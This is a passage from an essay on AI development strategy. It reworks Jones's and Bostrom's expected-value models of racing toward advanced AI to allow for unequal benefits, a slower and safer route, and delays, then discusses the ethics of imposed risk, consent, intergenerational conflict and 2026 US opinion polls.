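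The loser also has to believe that the winner will keep its promise. If the winner might break a 60–40 deal and take everything, racing alone is the better choice unless the developers are at least 86% sure that the winner will honour the deal. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break it without fear of punishment. Rivals would therefore do better to start sharing before anyone has won, perhaps by owning part of each other's projects or giving each other access to new models. Shared access would also make a decisive lead less likely, but more people could then misuse the models or lose control of them.

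## How shares and alternatives change the expected value

Two developers deciding whether to race consider what each might win. Everyone else shares the danger, and whether the race is good for them depends on how much of the benefit reaches them (premise 3) and whether a safer route could bring it instead (premise 4). The best-known results from Jones and Bostrom assume that everyone gains equally and compare advanced AI with never having it, so they leave out both factors. A little extra arithmetic can account for them. All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real risks, growth rates or shares.

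### Growth when the gains are unequal

In Jones's log-utility example, 40 years of AI at 10% annual growth raise consumption 55-fold and the value of a year of life from 6 to 10. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving the 40 years, so the expected value is 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, which is higher than the initial 6.

That is its value to someone whose own consumption rises 55-fold. If her consumption rises k-fold instead, she gains only if

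0.67 × (6 + ln k) > 6

This is true when k is above about 19. By Jones's figures, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, so she would need a larger gain than that to break even. Anyone who gains less is worse off than if nobody had run the AI.

Suppose everyone consumes the same amount today and average consumption rises 55-fold, but the growth divides in different ways:

| Who gets the growth | Value to those who gain less | Value to those who gain more | Average value |
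|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 55 times as much | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Half get 10 times as much, half get 99 times | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 90% get twice as much, 10% get 528 times | 4.5 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

In the second row, half of all people lose from the gamble even though their consumption rises tenfold. The average is still above 6, so someone who looked only at the average would run the AI. In the third row, even the average falls below 6, because the extra money goes to people who get little use out of it. Governments or owners could turn either of these rows into the first if they chose to redistribute.

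### A slower route to growth

Now suppose that more careful development brings 5% growth at a yearly risk of 0.1%. After 40 years, consumption has risen 7.4-fold, a year of life is worth 8, and humanity has a 96% chance of having survived. The expected value is 0.96 × 8 = 7.7, which is higher than that of either racing or having no AI.

The slower route also needs much less sharing to be good for everyone. A person comes out ahead if her consumption rises by about 28%, compared with 19-fold under racing. Even the people who gain most from racing should usually prefer the slower route, since racing would have to raise their consumption more than 230-fold to be worth 7.7 to them.

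The next table adds ordinary growth without AI and results for people with a risk aversion of 2, for whom the value of extra money falls faster as they get richer.

| Forty years of | Value with log utility | Value with risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no growth | 6 | 6 |
| No AI and 2% growth | 6.8 | 6.55 |
| Racing: 10% growth, 1% yearly risk | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Slower AI: 5% growth, 0.1% yearly risk | 7.7 | 6.6 |

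Racing for 40 years is slightly worse than ordinary growth even with log utility, the assumption most favourable to racing. The slower route ranks highest in both columns, though with a risk aversion of 2 it is barely better than having no AI.

The slower route does well because it cuts the yearly risk by nine tenths while only halving growth. With log utility, it beats racing as long as its yearly risk stays below about 0.44%. If it only halved the risk, to 0.5% a year, it would be worth about 6.5, a little less than racing. Risk would fall so much faster than growth only if people used the extra time to make AI safer, because spreading the same danger over more years gains nothing.

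### Longer lives for some people

Bostrom's basic calculation gives everyone who survives a successful launch another 1,400 years, compared with 40 years if nobody launches. Suppose instead that one person in ten gets the long life and the other nine keep their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years

Launching raises the average as long as (1 − x) × 176 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 77%. If only one person in a hundred gets the long life, the average after success is 53.6 years, and the break-even risk falls further, to about 25%.

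Someone who is sure to miss out on the anti-ageing treatment can expect 40 more years without a launch and (1 − x) × 40 with one, so any risk leaves her worse off. This counts only the length of her life, but Bostrom's models also allow for life getting better. If AI made her remaining years 25% better, she would break even at a 20% risk. So she may still have a reason to want AI, but a far weaker one than someone who can get the treatment.

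These averages barely reflect how few people benefit. At a 20% risk, launching raises average life expectancy even if only one person in 130 gets the treatment. Everyone else would lose eight of their 40 expected years so that this small group could live for centuries.

Late access does much less harm than exclusion. Suppose the treatment reaches a poor country 20 years after it reaches rich ones. A person there with a life expectancy of 40 years has about a 61% chance of surviving until it arrives, so her life expectancy after a successful launch is still about 865 years. Her break-even risk is 95%, almost the same as for someone who gets the treatment at once. A defender of speed therefore needs to show only that a cure for ageing would eventually reach nearly everyone, even if slowly.

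### Waiting for a safer launch

Those thresholds still depend on the assumption that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. Suppose everyone shares the benefits, and people can either launch now at a 20% risk or wait t years and launch at a 2% risk.

Launching now gives an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years.

Launching later gives 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × 0.98 × 1,400 years.

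In the second line, e^(−t/40) is the chance of surviving the wait. The first part is the number of years an average person lives before the launch, and the second is the number she can expect to live afterwards. The two options are equal when e^(−t/40) is 1,080/1,332, or about 0.81. That makes t about 8.4 years, so waiting is better only if it takes less time than that.

This result favours speed. For someone who counts only existing people and only the length of their lives, removing nine tenths of a very serious risk isn't worth a nine-year wait. Removing the risk completely would justify waiting about 9.2 years at most. By this measure, the many years that Lifland expects safety to need could easily be too long.

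Shorter waits are justified by smaller reductions in risk. A two-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 20% to below 16%, and a five-year wait if the risk falls to below 10%. The extra "year or two" that Amodei wants would therefore be worthwhile even if it made AI only moderately safer.

Unequal shares make waiting more attractive:

| Who gets the long life | Average years after success | Break-even risk, now or never | Longest wait worth making to cut the risk from 20% to 2% |
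|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 | 97% | 8.4 years |
| One person in ten | 176 | 77% | 10.9 years |
| One person in a hundred | 53.6 | 25% | 59 years |
| Nobody | 40 | 0% | No limit |

Narrowing access from everyone to one person in ten adds only two and a half years to the longest worthwhile wait. If only the average matters, access has to be extremely narrow before it changes the timetable much, which weakens the claim that inequality alone is enough to defeat the argument for speed.

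The effect is larger when waiting makes AI safer only gradually. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's method gives a best delay of about eight months when everyone benefits, 2.8 years when one person in ten does, and more than 13 years when one in a hundred does.

### Whether a good average justifies the risk

Suppose a launch carries a 50% risk of extinction and one person in ten would get the long life. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 88. If people already know who will get the treatment, life expectancy rises to 700 years for that tenth and falls to 20 for everyone else. If a lottery held after the launch decides who gets it, each person's life expectancy rises to 88 years. The average is the same in both cases, but everyone has a selfish reason to agree to the launch only if the lottery decides.

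Many philosophers think this difference matters morally. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that we should compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up gains and losses. He imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, who will keep getting painful shocks unless the station interrupts a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should stop the broadcast no matter how many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything close to what the technician is suffering.

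His view rules out killing people to make everyone else a little richer. It less clearly rules out killing people to extend others' lives, because a person who will die without AI also has a very strong complaint.

It is also unclear how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. Suppose a disease will kill one child in a hundred, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one in a thousand. Giving the vaccine to a million children saves 10,000 of them and kills 1,000 others. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging such cases by each person's prospects beforehand. Every child is safer with the vaccine, so no parent can object to it in advance on their child's behalf. Critics reply that we know the vaccine will kill some children, and that those children's complaints still count even though nobody yet knows who they are.

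Even on Frick's more permissive view, a launch must improve each person's own prospects. A launch could resemble the vaccine case if its benefits reached everyone and the risk were low enough, but one that benefits only one person in ten is more like testing a dangerous vaccine on children who will never be allowed to have it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued for a similar standard in 2003, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from cars and ambulances. If Hansson is right, premise 3 helps determine whether the risk is acceptable as well as how large the benefit is, because imposing the risk on people who won't share in the benefits would be wrong however large the total gain was.

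### What consent could mean

Häggström would allow superintelligence to be launched only with the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Getting every person's consent would be impossible, and people don't require it for ordinary risks, such as a pilot flying over their houses.

But ordinary risks are far smaller. About one American in 8,500 dies on the roads each year, so a 20% risk of extinction is about 1,700 times as large. People can also reduce their risk from traffic by staying at home, and courts can order a careless driver to compensate the victim's family. Neither is possible with extinction. So accepting traffic without asking everyone does little to justify letting a company risk extinction without asking anyone.

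A vote is the obvious substitute for individual consent, since democracies already use elections to settle disputes about public dangers such as nuclear power. But a majority can be unfair to a minority. If one person in ten would miss out on the benefits, the other nine could vote to risk her life for their own gain. A national vote would also leave out most of the people in danger.

Voting could be unfair to the dying as well. Bostrom describes how a series of reasonable decisions could postpone a launch forever. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will prefer to wait a few decades. By then, another fairly young and healthy group will be in charge and will prefer to wait again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if a single international body controls the date.

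The conflict between age groups is large in the example where waiting cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. Someone with about ten years left should accept a wait of only two years, while someone with 60 years left should accept almost 13. Any wait between these limits leaves one of them worse off than her own choice would.

### The people who die waiting

Defenders of speed reply that nobody consents to delay either. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about 19% of people now alive, or about 1.5 billion, would die during an 8.4-year wait for a safer launch. It seems unfair to require the consent of people a launch might kill but not of people who would die during a delay.

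One answer is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In a 1967 example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this would release deadly fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. Most people think the hospital must not make the gas, even though five people will die instead of one. The five have a strong claim to be saved, but that claim doesn't justify killing someone else to save them.

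This answer is weaker when a government bans AI development, because the government is then stopping other people from attempting a rescue, not just failing to help. But governments may stop rescues that endanger others, and an official who kept the hospital from making the gas wouldn't have murdered the five patients.

The AI case also differs from Foot's because the harm might not happen, and because it would kill the people being treated too. How similar the cases are depends mainly on who benefits. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is fairly good if everyone would receive the treatment, since everyone would then be a patient. But if most people would never receive it, they are like the person in Foot's next room, who is exposed to the fumes and gains nothing from the treatment.

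The reply about delay still rules out waiting for perfect safety. Once the risk is down to 2%, another year of delay that cuts it to 1.8% saves one person in 500 on average, but about one in 40 dies during that year. Someone with a fatal illness could then reasonably ask why she should die to protect others from such a small risk.

Comparing the deaths one for one also treats extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones, whose model does this too, acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view could justify accepting less risk. People who hold that view should be willing to wait longer than 8.4 years.

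### What the public wants

Polls suggest that very few Americans want AI development to go faster. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also thought it was going too fast.

In a second poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Only 14% chose the present pace and 5% a faster one, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but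 not stop it. Respondents to the CBS News poll were also optimistic about scientific advances, so wanting a slower pace doesn't mean rejecting the benefits.

Most people seem to want safety put first, even if they are concerned about rivals. Sada El-Balad reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to compete with China on AI, but 81% said safety should come before staying ahead. Some of them might answer differently if a slowdown let China take the lead.

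Many Americans also doubt premise 3. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 54% saw a high risk that AI will increase economic inequality, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Half said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society, so at least some people expect to gain from a technology they think is bad for society.

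Bostrom's models imply that older people have more reason to want AI soon, and the polls fit this to some extent. People under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But this may be because young people worry more about finding work, and pollsters did not ask them whether they would wait longer for a cure for ageing.

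None of these poll questions offered people longer lives in exchange for a risk of extinction, so the answers can't confirm Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk. Respondents might have been less cautious if the questions had mentioned deaths caused by delaying AI. Still, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, which is hard to reconcile with a strong public demand for speed.

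Trust may matter as much as the odds. In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a patient might reasonably refuse an operation from a surgeon she distrusts even if she would accept it from another surgeon. All four polls covered only Americans. People in poorer countries might be more eager for faster growth, or angrier about a danger created by companies whose profits they will never share.
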